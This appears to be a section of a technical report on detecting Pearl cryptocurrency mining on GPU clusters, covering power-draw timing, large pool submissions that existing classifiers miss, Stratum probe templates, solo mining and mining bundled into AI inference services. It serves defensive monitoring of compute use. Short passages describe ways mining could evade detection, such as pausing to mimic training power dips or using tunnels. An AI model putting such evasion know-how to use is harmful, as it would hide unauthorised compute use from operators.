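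Timing may be harder to fake. A Pearl miner has no optimizer updates, and miners on different GPUs do not need to synchronize. Checking a facility's power draw for the shared rhythm of a large training run would therefore probably not misidentify Pearl as one. But a miner that paused briefly at regular intervals might imitate the power dips of single-GPU training.

If Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier labelled half of all Pearl mining as training, an operator who relied on it to check network alarms would dismiss half of the correct alarms about Pearl mining.

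### Large messages to the pool

Pearl's pool traffic differs from that of the currencies in earlier sections. Suprnova's *Pearl (PRL) Stratum Protocol* (2026) documents a version of Stratum that the pool says other Pearl pools also use. The miner opens one long-lived TCP connection and sends `mining.authorize` with a wallet address. The pool sends a job, then confirms the authorization. Four of Suprnova's five ports use plain text and the fifth uses TLS.

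Pearl differs from Monero mainly in the size of its submissions. Each one includes rows and columns of the matrices, so it is about 137 kilobytes, roughly 600 times the size of a Monero submission, and fills about 94 full packets. On its adjustable ports, Suprnova aims for one submission every ten seconds, or about 1.2 gigabytes a day for each connection, nearly 500 times as much as in the earlier Monero example.

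Existing classifiers would probably miss this traffic. CJ-Sniffer discards flows whose packets are too large for ordinary mining. MineShark's window of 50 outbound packets would cover only about half of one submission, and CryptoCatch's ten packets would cover even less. In both cases, the packets would look like part of a file upload.

A classifier for Pearl could measure whole bursts instead of packets. Submissions stay the same size unless the pool's settings change, and the gaps between them are random. An experiment tracker that uploads images might send bursts about as large as Pearl's, but their sizes would usually vary from one upload to the next. The classifier would need testing on real cluster traffic, and on several pools because the submission size depends on the matrix dimensions.

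### A new probe template

The probe needs less adjustment. Suprnova's documentation gives the replies that different opening messages should produce:

| Message from the probe | Reply from the pool |
|---|---|
| `mining.subscribe` or `login` | Error 20 |
| `mining.authorize` without a wallet | Error 24, "wallet is missing" |
| `mining.authorize` with a malformed wallet | Error 25, "invalid wallet" |
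| `mining.authorize` with a valid wallet | A job, then `true` |

CryptoCatch's Bitcoin template might already identify a Pearl pool by accident, since it treats error 20 as a refusal from a mining server. A stricter probe that ignores unsupported-command errors would miss the pool. With a Pearl template, the operator could send a valid wallet address and look for a job with the fields `header`, `height`, `job_id` and `target`. An unrelated server would be very unlikely to return all four, and the operator could also check the block height against Pearl's public ledger.

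One probe template may not cover every pool, because AlphaPool gave Basu's miner a challenge before sending it any jobs, while Suprnova's documentation includes no such step. Nobody has published a test of a Pearl probe, but judging from the protocol, one would probably work on public pools.

Network evidence should therefore remain useful for detecting miners that connect directly to these pools, even if GPU readings become ambiguous. A miner can change its memory use or how steadily it works, but it still has to request jobs in a format the pool supports. Tunnels and relays would defeat the probe, as they do for other currencies.

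### Mining without a pool

Pearl miners can also do without a pool more easily than most, because solo mining can pay on datacenter GPUs, while it may rarely pay for other currencies. By Basu's figures, an H100 computes roughly 600 terahashes per second and the network produces 800 blocks a day. A node with eight H100s would therefore find a block, worth around $2,000 at the June price, about every six days on average. A cluster with 1,024 H100s would find about 20 a day.

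FriendliAI, an inference company, hosts a model card from Pearl that describes this setup. The user runs a Pearl node and connects it to the software that serves the model. The node is a program that keeps a copy of the ledger and communicates with other nodes. If it runs on the cluster, the gateway sensor would record connections to other Pearl nodes rather than to a pool.

Those nodes may still respond to a probe. Pearl's node software derives from a Bitcoin program, and Bitcoin nodes normally answer a greeting from unknown machines, so a separate probe template could probably identify Pearl nodes. A reply would show that the machine takes part in Pearl's network, but not that it mines. If the user's node is outside the cluster and requires a password, the probe would get only a refusal.

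### When permitted AI work also mines

Some software already combines mining with serving AI models. FriendliAI hosts a version of the language model Qwen3.6-27B whose model card describes using the same multiplication to answer a prompt and produce a share for a mining pool. OpenJarvis, a tool for running AI models, has built-in commands for starting a Pearl miner that also serves a model.

These examples involve inference. Despite Together AI's description, it is less certain that training can also be used for mining. Training usually uses floating-point numbers, but Komargodski and Weinstein's scheme uses integers, and they list extending it to floating-point numbers as an open problem.

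Suppose a research group has permission to run an inference service and adds Pearl mining to it. Telemetry would correctly label the job as inference, the scheduler's log would record its approval, and a probe could confirm the mining pool. The operator still couldn't determine from this evidence whether the group was allowed to mine, which is the same difficulty as with covert training.

The operator therefore needs a rule about mining itself, not just about what the GPU computes. The group is using the operator's hardware and electricity to earn coins, and the extra work may slow the service. A stricter operator might treat any undeclared mining as a violation, while another might allow it if the coins go to the organization.

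Mining can also send a tenant's data outside the cluster. Each submission to a Suprnova-style pool includes rows and columns of the matrices the GPU multiplied. In a real inference job, these would be pieces of the model's weights and of the activations produced by users' prompts. TLS would protect them in transit, but the pool could read them. For a private model, this leak may be a more serious violation than the mining itself.

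An operator that allows Pearl could require users to declare their mining and route all permitted mining through its own proxy. Any other connection to a Pearl pool or node would then break the rules, whatever the GPU was computing. The operator could enforce this using network addresses and probe replies, without reading the wallet address inside the connection.
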